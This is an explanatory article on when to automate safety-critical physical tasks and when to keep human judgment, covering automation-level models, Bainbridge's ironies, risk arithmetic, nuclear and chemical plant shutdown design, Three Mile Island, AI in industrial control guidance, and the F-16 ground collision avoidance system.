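# When to automate safety-critical physical tasks and when to keep human judgment

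## What it means to hand a physical task to a computer

Automation is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine, today usually a computer that reads sensors and drives motors, valves or pumps. A task is safety-critical if a mistake in it can injure or kill someone. Computers now steer cars, shut down nuclear reactors and dose insulin, and engineers and regulators in each field have had to decide how to divide the work between the computer and a person. The fields differ greatly, but debates about them use much the same concepts. Most of these concepts come from psychologists and engineers who studied pilots, air-traffic controllers and industrial plant operators in the second half of the twentieth century.

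### One task in four stages

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits tasks such as keeping a car in its lane into four stages, though they feel like a single act to an experienced driver. In the first stage, the driver's eyes or a camera behind the windshield pick up the painted lines. In the second, the driver or a computer interprets that information and determines, for example, that the car is drifting left and will cross the line in about a second. In the third, the driver or computer chooses an action, which might be to steer right, to brake, or to do nothing because the driver means to change lanes. In the fourth, the driver's hands or an electric motor turns the steering column.

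A computer can take on each stage of a task to a different degree, and lane keeping alone comes in at least five versions, so asking whether a car "is automated" is not very useful.

| | Gathers information | Interprets it | Chooses the action | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver alone | driver | driver | driver | driver |
| Warning sound when the car drifts | both | both | driver | driver |
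| Brief correction of a drift | both | both | computer, for a moment | computer, for a moment |
| Continuous steering while the driver watches | both | both | computer | computer |
| Driverless car | computer | computer | computer | computer |

The warning sound is an example of computer assistance, in which a computer supplies warnings, scores or advice, and a person decides and acts. The brief correction, the continuous steering and the driverless car are examples of computer control, in which the computer carries out all or part of the task without waiting for a person to approve each action. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), an engineering society's standard for the car industry, however, does not count the brief correction as driving automation, because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role.

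Researchers still measure the degree of automation on a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 for remotely operated undersea vehicles. *A Mature Role for Automation*, an essay for engineers who run large websites, prints it in full. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it lists the options, narrows them to a few, or suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. From level 7 upward the computer acts without waiting for approval or a veto. It always informs the person at level 7, only on request at level 8, only if it decides to at level 9, and never at level 10. The step from assistance to control falls between levels 5 and 6, because at level 6 the computer acts even if the person doesn't respond. The 2000 model applies the scale to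 each stage separately. A lane warning is high on the scale for the first two stages and at the lowest level for the last two.

When a computer steers continuously, the driver becomes a supervisor, who watches the computer do the task and has to step in when it fails. A takeover is the moment when the person resumes control, either by choice or because the computer signals them to. One reason for a takeover is that the car is leaving its operating conditions, which are the places, weather and speeds (or, for a medical device, the patients) that engineers designed the system for and regulators approved it for. A lane-keeping system that works on dry highways with fresh paint may have no visible lane markings to follow on a snow-covered farm road.

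Takeovers are part of what researchers call traded control, in which either the person or the computer steers. In shared control, both steer at once, and the driver feels the computer's force through the steering wheel. Researchers still disagree about which is safer. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents the dispute as a debate about the known pitfalls of automation.

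### How far to go

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also proposed a procedure for setting the degree of automation. The designer picks a provisional degree for each stage and first evaluates four effects on the person: mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and skill loss. Automation can lower mental workload, or raise it if the person has to supervise the computer. Situation awareness is the person's grasp of what is going on and what will happen next. Complacency is the habit of trusting the computer without checking it, and skill loss is the decline of an ability the person rarely needs because of the computer. The designer considers the computer's reliability and the consequences of its errors only after evaluating these effects. If either evaluation finds a problem, the designer chooses a different degree.

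A reliability figure describes the computer, but the harm from a failure depends on what the person does in the next few seconds. Suppose a camera loses the lane once in every 1,000 kilometers. A driver who covers 15,000 kilometers a year will have fifteen such failures, few enough that each is a surprise. If the system only gives warnings, these failures hardly matter, because the driver is steering anyway. But if the system steers continuously, the driver may have stopped following the traffic when the camera fails, which makes the same camera dangerous.

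One hope behind the graded scale was that a middle level would combine the benefits of automation and human control. Endsley and Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), described intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved and so preserve their awareness. However, Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to a later paper of Kaber's, agreed with him that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that researchers should move from constrained, artificial set-ups to the problems of real operating environments. The four stages and four effects are more useful as a list of things a designer must check than as a formula for choosing the right level.

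### The list of 1951

An older, simpler method is to compare how well people and machines do a task. Ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University did this for American air-traffic control in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). They concluded that people are better at sensing faint signals (the eye can detect the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night), recognizing patterns, improvising, recalling relevant experience years later, reasoning from particular cases to a general rule, and exercising judgment. They concluded that machines are better in speed and force, routine repetition, computation, brief storage of information, and doing many things at once.

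Some entries were based on measurements. In one experiment, the researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them the instruments and asked them to level the aircraft. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving a control, far longer than an autopilot would need. The psychologists admitted that other entries were little better than informed opinion.

An engineer who uses the list as a design rule gives each job to the person or the computer, depending on which does it better. In the car, the computer would steer, because it reacts faster and does not get bored, and the driver would deal with surprises. This sounds sensible, and versions of the list have stayed in use ever since.

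The list is out of date. It reserved recognizing patterns and learning general rules from examples for people, but computers now do both. Fitts and colleagues acknowledged that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. Even an updated list would not give the designer a measure of how much better one performer is, on which roads, or how much harm results when the better performer fails. It would also treat abilities as fixed, although a driver who faces a surprise after an hour of idleness does not perform like one who has been steering all along. Fitts wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list.

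The 1951 report contains much better advice than the list that made it famous. It considered four roles for people: none at all, monitor of an automatic system, performer of a few critical functions, and main controller with the help of good displays. The psychologists thought people were poorly suited to monitoring, because those who wait for hours for something to go wrong become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep. A controller who has not been following the traffic also cannot make intelligent decisions about it in an emergency. They proposed instead, as a working principle, that "machines should monitor men", and pointed to the railroads, where people had long controlled the trains while automatic equipment did most of the watching for collisions.

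### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic statement of the idea that automation changes the person who remains. Writing chiefly about industrial control rooms, Bainbridge argued that designers who try to remove the operator because they see him as unreliable make errors of their own, which become a major source of operating problems. They also automate the easy tasks and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of rare and hard ones that they could not think how to automate.

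Operators who monitor an automated process also lose practice at controlling it by hand. An experienced operator can change a process's setting with few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. When people stop making these corrections, they first lose their sense of how large to make them and when. A veteran who has spent years watching a screen may therefore perform like a beginner when taking over, usually after something has already gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Bainbridge concluded that operators then need to be more skilled and less busy than average, but the design has had the opposite effect.

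A supervisor who has to act at once also lacks knowledge of what the process is currently doing. In manually controlled plants, operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but the supervisor has no time to do so. The first generation of supervisors can at least draw on what they learned when they did the work by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on those skills, which later generations could not be expected to have.

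Monitoring a computer is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge, citing laboratory research from 1950, claimed that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the process instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, an operator cannot check its decisions as it makes them, which Bainbridge called an impossible task.

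Automatic control can also hide problems that the supervisor is supposed to find. If a tire slowly loses air and pulls the car to the right, the lane-keeping computer steers further and further left to keep the car straight. The driver learns of the problem only when the computer reaches its limit and disengages, minutes after someone steering by hand would have felt the pull. Bainbridge advised that the computer should check for unusual corrections of its own, and that automatic systems should fail obviously.

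Her other remedies depend on how much time there is to respond. If a shutdown is simple and cheap, the computer should shut the process down. If a failure develops over minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If it takes a few seconds and gives no warning, the response must be automatic and reliable, and if engineers cannot build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. For the cases in between, she recommended a period of manual control in every shift or regular practice in a simulator. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automatic systems, which hardly ever need a person, may need the largest investment in training one.

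A system can have every one of the ironies Bainbridge described and still kill fewer people than manual control did, so they don't amount to a case against automation. She cited laboratory studies and experience from plants, but she did not measure how often the ironies end in injury. Some tasks also need no supervisor. *Human involvement in autonomous decision-making systems*, a 2023 paper from Oxford and Bristol, gives the example of traffic lights, which run without a person at a control board and which nobody wants to replace with a human signaler. During an operation, however, a person would almost certainly watch over the anesthetic even if a machine gave part of it. The paper treats the need for oversight and its feasibility as separate questions. Designers have often decided that a task needs oversight and forgotten to check whether a person can provide it.

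### Person, computer and combination

For a given task and set of operating conditions, the choice depends on how much harm to expect if a person does the task alone, if a computer does it alone, and if the two do it together in each of the ways a designer could arrange.

*Human versus automation in responding to failures*, which Sheridan and Parasuraman published in 2000, works out the simplest case, in which someone or something has to detect a failure. The method needs the probability of a failure, the rates at which the person and the computer miss failures and raise false alarms, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If the benefits of right decisions are set at zero, the expected harm per trip is

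expected harm = p × m × L + (1 − p) × f × S

where p is the probability that a dangerous drift occurs, m the share of drifts that the driver or computer misses, L the harm from a miss, f the rate of false alarms on trips without a drift, and S the harm from a false alarm.

A computer that misses fewer dangers than a human driver can still do more harm overall through nuisance activations, the actions it takes when nothing is wrong. In an invented example, a car drifts dangerously on one trip in 10,000. The driver misses 10 percent of drifts and the computer misses 1 percent, but the computer jerks the wheel needlessly on one trip in 1,000 and the driver on only one in 100,000. If a missed drift does 1,000 units of harm and a needless jerk does 1, the expected harm per trip is about 0.010 units with the driver and 0.002 with the computer, which makes the computer five times safer. In dense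 traffic, where a needless jerk does 20 units of harm, the driver's figure barely changes but the computer's rises to 0.021, so the driver is about twice as safe. The two are equally safe when a needless jerk does about 9 units of harm.

A computer and a supervising driver may together miss far more than the product of their separate miss rates. If the computer misses 1 percent of drifts and the driver misses 10 percent, multiplying gives 0.1 percent for the pair. This assumes that a driver catches as much when watching as when steering, and that the two fail independently, although low sun can blind a camera and a driver together. If the supervising driver catches only one in five of the drifts that the computer misses, the pair misses 0.8 percent, which is hardly better than the computer alone, and any mistaken takeovers reduce that small gain.

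If the driver steers instead and the computer steps in only when a drift becomes dangerous, the driver stays alert and practiced, and misses 10 percent of drifts. The computer catches 99 percent of those, so together they miss 0.1 percent if their failures are independent, though the computer will also sometimes jerk the car needlessly. With the roles reversed, the same driver and computer miss eight times as many. This is the arithmetic behind the 1951 advice that machines should monitor people.

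Early experiments support the warning that people and computers have to be tested together. In one study that Bainbridge reviewed, people controlled a single simple process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another, performance got worse with the computer's help because operators still made the decisions and now had to check the computer as well. These were small simulator studies and their numbers do not carry over to a modern car, but the results suggest that help is most useful when the person has too much to do.

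The fair human benchmark for a computer is the rate of harm when people do the same task under comparable conditions. People most often overlook the need for comparable conditions. Suppose that drivers crash once per million kilometers on highways and five times per million in towns, and that they split their distance evenly between the two. Their average is three crashes per million kilometers. A computer that drives only on highways and crashes twice per million kilometers looks safer than the average driver, but it crashes twice as often as people do on the same roads. Crashes that follow a human takeover should also count against the computer, because otherwise it could improve its record by handing over control just before impact.

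### The accidents that did not happen

People often skip the comparison and count only human errors. Holbrook, a researcher at NASA's Langley Research Center, quotes an estimate that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 percent of aviation accidents. He also quotes a 2016 statement in which the ride-hailing company Uber inferred that operators of future air taxis would want full autonomy as quickly as possible. The reasoning is that if people cause four in five accidents, removing them would prevent that many.

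That would follow if people did nothing except cause accidents. Holbrook replies with a thought experiment that also counts the malfunctions pilots handle. From 2007 to 2016, the world's jets made 244 million departures and had 388 accidents. At 80 percent, about 310 of those accidents involved human error. Pilots deal with an aircraft malfunction on about 20 percent of normal flights, or about 49 million flights over the same period. The ratio is roughly 157,000 such flights for every accident involving human error. ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article from a pilots' union, takes this to show that "pilots cause safety every day".

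The ratio of 157,000 to one overstates how many accidents pilots prevent for each one they help to cause. Most malfunctions are presumably minor and would have ended well with a less able pilot or with none, and a computer could have handled many of the others. ALPA also has an obvious interest in the answer. But even if only one in 10,000 of the flights with malfunctions would have crashed without the pilot's action, pilots still prevented about 4,900 accidents in the decade, compared with 310 in which human error played a part. A computer that replaced them would have to prevent nearly all of those 4,900 accidents before removing human error brought any gain, and it would add whatever new failures its designers had built in.

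Nobody knows whether one in 10,000 is the right figure, because airlines and regulators investigate accidents closely but have little data on what people did on the flights that went well. When an operator departs from the usual routine and averts a crash, the statistics usually show only another uneventful flight. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, a 2019 NASA report, objects that decisions about aircraft design, including decisions to remove people, therefore rest on a small and unrepresentative sample. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's reasoning to the safety profession, arguing that training, procedures and automation all aim to limit variation in human behavior, yet few of them would work if people did not vary what they do to make up for the gaps. Measuring how much people contribute to safety requires studying ordinary operations,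 or removing the person under test conditions and seeing what the computer fails to catch.

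## Nuclear reactors and chemical plants: automatic shutdown and the operator's role

Nuclear engineers divide emergency work between equipment and people mainly by how soon action is needed. Automatic equipment stops the reactor and starts the emergency cooling, and operators make the decisions that can wait. Chemical engineers use many of the same devices, but they divide the work with a calculation that assigns a probability of failure to the operator and to each piece of equipment.

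### How a reactor shuts itself down

In a pressurized-water reactor, the most common type, uranium fuel heats water under high pressure. Sensors measure the water's pressure, temperature and flow, and the intensity of the nuclear chain reaction. If readings pass a preset limit, the reactor protection system cuts the current to the electromagnetic devices that hold the control rods above the fuel, without needing anyone's approval. The rods, which absorb neutrons, drop into the core within a few seconds and stop the chain reaction. A power failure also releases the rods, so it shuts down the reactor too. Operators can trigger the shutdown with a switch.

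The fuel still needs cooling after the reactor shuts down. Radioactive decay produces about 6 percent of the reactor's full heat at first and around 1 percent several hours later. In a reactor with a heat output of 3,000 megawatts, 1 percent is 30 megawatts, enough to melt the fuel if the water boils away. Emergency pumps therefore also start automatically, and operators manage the cooling over the following hours and days.

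A protection system with only one pressure sensor would miss a dangerous condition whenever that sensor failed. Reliance on a single sensor contributed to two airliner crashes. Many reactors have four sensors for each important quantity and shut down when any two of them pass the limit, which engineers call two-out-of-four voting. Suppose each sensor misses a dangerous condition one time in 100, gives a false signal equally often, and fails independently of the others.

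| Sensors that must signal | Dangerous condition missed | Needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 of 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 50 |
| 2 of 2 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 3,400 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

Two-out-of-four voting misses a dangerous condition only if at least three sensors fail together. The probability of that is 4q³(1 − q) + q⁴, where q is the probability that one sensor fails. The fourth sensor also makes maintenance easier, because technicians can remove one for testing while the other three work as a two-out-of-three system. *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, calls for both properties. No single random failure should disable a system of the highest importance, and the design should allow for equipment that is out of service.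 The draft also calls for designers to minimize needless activations.

The figure of 1 in 250,000 depends heavily on the sensors failing independently. If one failure in 20 has a cause that disables all four, such as a technician's calibration mistake, the system misses about 1 dangerous condition in 2,000. More sensors of the same kind would hardly help. ONR treats common-cause failure as the limit on what redundancy can achieve, and asks for the most important systems to detect a fault in more than one way, preferably by measuring different quantities. A leak, for example, can be detected by a fall in pressure in the reactor or a rise in the surrounding building.

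### The thirty-minute rule

British inspectors judge a reactor's design against ONR's Safety Assessment Principles. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for those inspectors, gives the principle that safety systems should start automatically and work without human help when a fault develops in less than about 30 minutes. The equipment has to be large enough as well as fast, so an emergency water tank that empties in ten minutes would not meet the principle even if its pump started instantly.

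The guide compares the British rule with those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the association of western European regulators. The IAEA calls for automatic safety actions where "prompt and reliable action would be necessary", and lets designers rely on operators where there is enough time and a written procedure. For safety analysis, it suggests counting on operators only after, for example, "30 minutes for control room actions or 60 minutes for field actions". Field actions require someone to go out into the plant.

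A designer who wants credit for an operator's action, meaning permission to count on it in the safety analysis, has to work out a timeline. Suppose an alarm shows that a cooling-water tank is draining, and operators must open a second supply within 45 minutes. They need 12 minutes to recognize the problem and plan a response, but the designer has to assume that they start opening the valves at minute 30. If that takes 8 minutes, they finish at minute 38, with 7 to spare. If the tank lasted only 35 minutes, the designer could not count on them, although they would probably finish by minute 20. The designer would have to automate the action or install a bigger tank.

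The 30-minute figure reflects the reasoning that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and facing many alarms at once. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. Some simple tasks are exceptions. For example, a crane driver already at the controls who only has to stop the crane can be credited with responding much sooner.

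Regulators also differ on when the 30 minutes begin. The European association counts from the event that starts the trouble. Under ONR's 2024 guide, the time runs from when operators receive an indication of that event, while under ONR's 2026 draft it runs from the fault. If a fault takes ten minutes to set off an alarm, operators would have 30 minutes after the alarm to respond under the guide but only 20 under the draft. ONR consulted on the draft from July to September and, according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), expected to have the final version in December 2026.

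The American standard allows operators more time for rarer faults. Designers use the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 1994) to decide whether an action "might be accomplished by operator action or must be accomplished by an automatic action". It allows 5 minutes to diagnose a common fault, 10 for an infrequent one and 20 for a rare one. The designer then adds 1, 3 or 5 minutes respectively, plus a minute for each switch or valve the operator has to work. *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions* (2014), by Lee, Lee and colleagues at a Korean power-plant design company, calculates that designers could therefore count on a single operator action after 7, 14 or 26 minutes. It notes that Korean analyses assume 30 minutes for every fault. For a break in one particular pipe, designers count on operators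 after 10 minutes at the American reference plant and after 30 at Korean plants based on it. The American Nuclear Society's current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), also covers how plants validate and track such times.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has approved some manual actions that operators must complete in under 15 minutes. An industry paper circulated with NRC staff comments (2008) lists several, including stopping the main coolant pumps when the water in the reactor comes too close to boiling. The paper proposed allowing almost no time for diagnosis if at least two separate alarms sounded. NRC staff called this unrealistic because a fault that also disabled the plant's computers would set off a cascade of alarms.

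The NRC also considered requiring more automation. In 1982, staff working on *Item B-17* assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 demands, and that trained operators fail once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. On these assumptions, automating an early action would make it fail a hundred times less often, but staff estimated that the program would remove less than 3 percent of the plants' total risk to the public, at a cost of $72 million. This estimate of the reduction appears too low because it multiplies the risk from operator error by the share of emergency actions that operators perform, although that risk already comes only from those actions. Without this step, the reduction would be between 13 and 14 percent. Staff warned that a more detailed analysis could change the ratio of benefit to cost by a factor of 10 to 100 in either direction. In 2000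 the NRC closed the issue without new requirements, citing better training, simulators and emergency procedures. The case for some time threshold is strong, but none of this evidence shows that it should be 30 minutes.

### Assigning one function, step by step

Some decisions about whether to assign a task to a human or to automatic control depend on more than time. *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions to Human or Automatic Control* (Pulliam, Price and colleagues, 1983), written for the NRC, sets out a formal procedure in which designers propose an assignment, test it, and revise it if it fails. Keeping enough water in the reactor is a good example because it involves both very fast and very slow decisions.

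Designers first ask whether automation is mandatory and whether it is technically feasible. After a large pipe break, water can fall below the top of the fuel before anyone works out what happened, so automatic equipment has to start the emergency pumps. This is feasible because a drop in pressure is easy to detect. Designers then ask whether the task requires a person and whether a person could do it. The procedure includes checklists of conditions hostile to people, such as radiation, cold and noise, and of tasks beyond human ability. These would rule out having someone turn a valve by hand next to a leaking reactor, but might allow an operator to control the same valve from the control room.

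If neither a person nor a machine clearly suits the whole function, designers split it and ask the questions again for each part. Here the parts might be starting the pumps, switching them to another source when the tank runs low, and deciding when to stop them. Some older American plants left the switch to operators, who had to finish before the tank ran dry. Larger breaks gave them less time, so automation is the better choice for those. When to stop the pumps depends on whether the leak has ended, which operators have to judge from several readings. Designers might give this decision to people. Under the procedure, they would then consider what help operators need, such as a display showing how close the water is to boiling. Designers also record what is left for people to do where automation has the main role.

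In the second phase, designers test the provisional assignment with six questions. Can people meet the technical demands of the task? Are the demands it places on them acceptable? Is the cost acceptable? Are the human-factors arrangements adequate? Do operators have enough help with their thinking? Is the job as satisfying as it could be? For an existing control room, reviewers skip the questions on cost, human-factors arrangements and job satisfaction.

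Pulliam and colleagues called the assignment problem intractable and did not expect the procedure to solve it completely. Many of the answers still depend on expert judgment, much as the 1951 list did, but designers must write down their reasons and test them. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) still includes the procedure in its review of the industry's guidance.

The NRC now reviews designs with its *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). Applicants first study what went wrong at similar plants. They then break the goal of safety down into functions, the systems that perform them, and individual components. They define each function, such as controlling the amount of water in the reactor, before deciding who or what will perform it. Next, they analyze the operators' tasks, design the displays, write procedures, train the staff, and test whether the whole arrangement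 works. The NRC also warns plants that are changing their equipment against relying on procedures and training to make up for weaknesses in the design.

### Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, and the protection system shut the reactor down within about eight seconds. The valve should have closed as the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the electrical signal to close, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed.

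About two minutes into the accident, low pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected some 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators were watching the pressurizer, a tank connected to the reactor whose water level normally showed whether the system had enough water. The level was rising because water and steam were flowing up toward the open valve. Their training had taught them not to let the tank fill completely, since they could then lose control of the pressure. About two and a half minutes after the pumps started, the operators stopped one and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. The water later fell below the top of the fuel, and about half of the core melted. The leak stopped only when a supervisor who had come in for the next shift suggested closing a backup valve. Little radiation escaped, and the average dose to people nearby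 was small.

A presidential commission concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. This is strong evidence against letting people switch off a safety system in the first minutes. Under the British rule, for 30 minutes operators should not be able to disable or reduce a working safety system while its protection signal is still active. Pressure at Three Mile Island was still low, so such a rule would have kept the emergency cooling pumps running.

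The operators' fear of a full pressurizer had some basis, however. According to the industry paper that NRC staff reviewed in 2008, emergency pumps that start when nothing is wrong can fill the pressurizer and force water through the safety valves. A valve may then stick open and cause the kind of leak the pumps are meant to compensate for. Operators may have less than ten minutes to stop the pumps. If they could never override them, an unnecessary start could turn into an accident.

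The automatic equipment at Three Mile Island also needed human help. Backup pumps for the steam generators started as designed, but someone had left two valves closed, so no water got through until an operator found and opened them eight minutes later. Another crew had already made the same error with the emergency cooling. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, the same kind of relief valve stuck open and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at low power, and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes. Engineers at the company that designed both reactors wanted to warn other plants, but no clear warning reached Three Mile Island in time. A light that showed the relief valve's real position, or different training, might therefore have prevented the accident without restricting the operators' ability to override the automatic systems.

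The accident supports limiting one kind of override more than it supports removing the operators. ONR lets operators start a safety system before the automatic signal does and restore one that has failed, but not stop one that is responding correctly to a current demand. Voting makes this restriction more acceptable because two signals would have to be faulty to cause a false demand.

In *When to Trust the Operators* (2013), an exchange between two control engineers in the trade magazine *Control*, Harold Wade argued that designers cannot foresee every abnormal situation, so they must leave room for operators to intervene. Béla Lipták agreed, but compared safety automation to an airbag. Nobody can turn the airbag off, but it leaves the driver in control. The comparison works for a reactor shutdown, which makes the reactor safer even when nothing was wrong. It fits emergency pumps less well,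 because running them unnecessarily can cause damage.

### Multiplying the layers in a chemical plant

Chemical plants differ too much for one time rule to suit them all, so their engineers often use layer-of-protection analysis instead. They estimate how often something will go wrong and multiply that by the probability that each safeguard will fail to stop it.

Take a vessel in which a chemical reaction gives off heat. Its cooling control fails about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm then sounds, and an operator has 20 minutes to turn on backup cooling. If the temperature keeps rising, an automatic shutdown system with its own sensor and valve cuts off the supply of chemicals. Suppose the operator fails one time in 10 and the shutdown system one time in 200. The expected frequency of an explosion is

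0.1 × 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.00005 per year,

or once in 20,000 years. If the company accepts at most one such explosion in 10,000 years, the design passes. Without the operator the figure is once in 2,000 years, and with an operator who misses half the alarms it is once in 4,000, so the design fails in both cases.

Analysts usually assume that an operator responding to an alarm will fail one time in 10. They use this figure only when the alarm is clear, the response is written down and practiced, and the operator has enough time, often at least 10 minutes. The cause of the problem must not also disable the alarm. This failure rate is ten times as high as the one NRC staff assumed for stressed reactor operators. It is a planning value, and operators in a badly run control room could fail more often.

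The international standard IEC 61508 covers electrical and electronic safety systems in general, including automatic shutdown systems, and IEC 61511 adapts it for the process industries. Both standards sort systems that rarely have to act into four safety integrity levels (SILs) by their average probability of failing when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Fails at most |
|---|---|---|
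| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 time in 10 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 time in 100 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 time in 10,000 |

The level applies to the whole chain of sensor, computer and valve, and it depends on how often technicians test the chain. Suppose a hidden fault disables the system about once in 100 years. With a test every year, a fault goes unnoticed for half a year on average, which gives a failure probability of 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or SIL 2. With a test every four years, a fault goes unnoticed for two years on average, and the probability rises to 0.02, or SIL 1. To meet the target without relying on the operator, the company would need a system that fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, which is on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3.

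Multiplying the probabilities also requires that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the shutdown system share a temperature sensor, which accounts for 0.003 of the shutdown system's failure probability of 0.005. If the sensor sticks, both safeguards fail. The probability that both fail then rises from 0.0005 to about 0.0032, and an explosion would be expected about once every 3,100 years.

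The result is much worse if the normal cooling control uses the same sensor. If a stuck sensor causes one in ten of the cooling failures, such a failure happens once in 100 years, with no alarm or shutdown. The plant would then explode about once a century on average, even with every safeguard in the original calculation. Engineers therefore give the shutdown system a sensor and valve separate from those that run the plant day to day.

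### AI in industrial control systems

Designers of both kinds of plant now have to decide where to use machine learning. The main joint guidance from governments is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published in December 2025 with agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means the computers and devices that control physical equipment. The guidance focuses on systems that learn from data, including language models and AI agents, and treats the fixed logic of a conventional shutdown system separately.

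CISA and its partner agencies find predictive models useful near the equipment, for example to spot a generator that is likely to fail within 30 days. They place language models mainly in business systems, where the models work on data exported from the plant. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. They warn that such models can invent plausible but false information, and that AI systems may respond too slowly for real-time control, become less accurate as the plant changes, and be hard to audit.

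CISA recommends keeping a human in the loop when AI actively controls a process, but acknowledges that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Requiring a person's approval does not protect against a fault that requires a response within ten seconds. Two of CISA's other recommendations suit fast processes better: setting limits on what counts as safe behavior, and returning automatically to conventional control when the AI's output falls below set standards. CISA also recommends that staff practice working without the AI and check its output against other sensors or their own senses, so that they keep the skills needed if it fails.

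In a layer-of-protection analysis, an AI controller counts first as a possible cause of accidents. If it lets the vessel overheat once every two years instead of once every ten, explosions become five times as frequent, even if every safeguard works as well as before. And if the operator relies on the same AI to explain the alarm, one error can both cause the problem and hide it, so the operator's response should no longer get full credit for reducing risk.

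Language models have improved since CISA's guidance came out, so its view of their reliability may soon be out of date. Engineers would still have to show that a model is reliable enough. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 100 demands, they need about 300 realistic tests without a failure. For once in 10,000, the rate NRC staff assumed for automatic controls, they need about 30,000. Using four copies of one model and acting when any two agree would not reduce that number much, because the copies would tend to make the same mistakes.

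ONR's 2026 draft, which is newer than the CISA guidance, tells designers to avoid complexity in safety systems and to manage the risk of software design faults, which repeat in every copy. When AI helps write a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, the draft says the plant's owner should check that the material is fit for its purpose and tell readers where AI has substantially influenced the content or analysis. If the AI leaves a fault out of the analysis, designers may never build an automatic response to that fault, so the AI can affect safety without operating any equipment.

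## Fighter jets that pull themselves out of a dive

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the American F-16 fighter takes the controls for a few seconds only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot does the rest of the flying. This reverses the order used in a reactor, where automatic equipment acts first and people take over once there is time to think.

Pilots call it controlled flight into terrain when a working aircraft crashes into the ground. This can happen when a hard turn drains blood from the pilot's brain, which can make the pilot pass out within seconds. It can also happen when a pilot loses track of the horizon in cloud or concentrates on a target for too long. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, attributed 26 percent of F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 deaths to such crashes.

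### The last possible moment

Before takeoff, the pilot loads a digital terrain map. In flight, the computer works out the aircraft's position from GPS and motion sensors and uses the map to draw a profile of the highest ground ahead. It also keeps recalculating the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover immediately. When that path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at 5 G, or five times the force of gravity. Once the aircraft is clear of the ground, the pilot gets control back. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) notes that Auto GCAS uses no machine learning.

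A fixed minimum altitude would be simpler but would work badly. At constant speed, a pull-up costs a height of

height lost = (v²/g) × ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)],

where v is the speed, g the acceleration of gravity, n the pull in G and γ the angle of the dive. At 650 knots and 5 G, an aircraft loses about 3,200 feet if it is diving at 50 degrees and about 140 feet if it is diving at 10. A limit of 3,200 feet would rule out low flying, and a limit of 140 feet would be useless in a steep dive.

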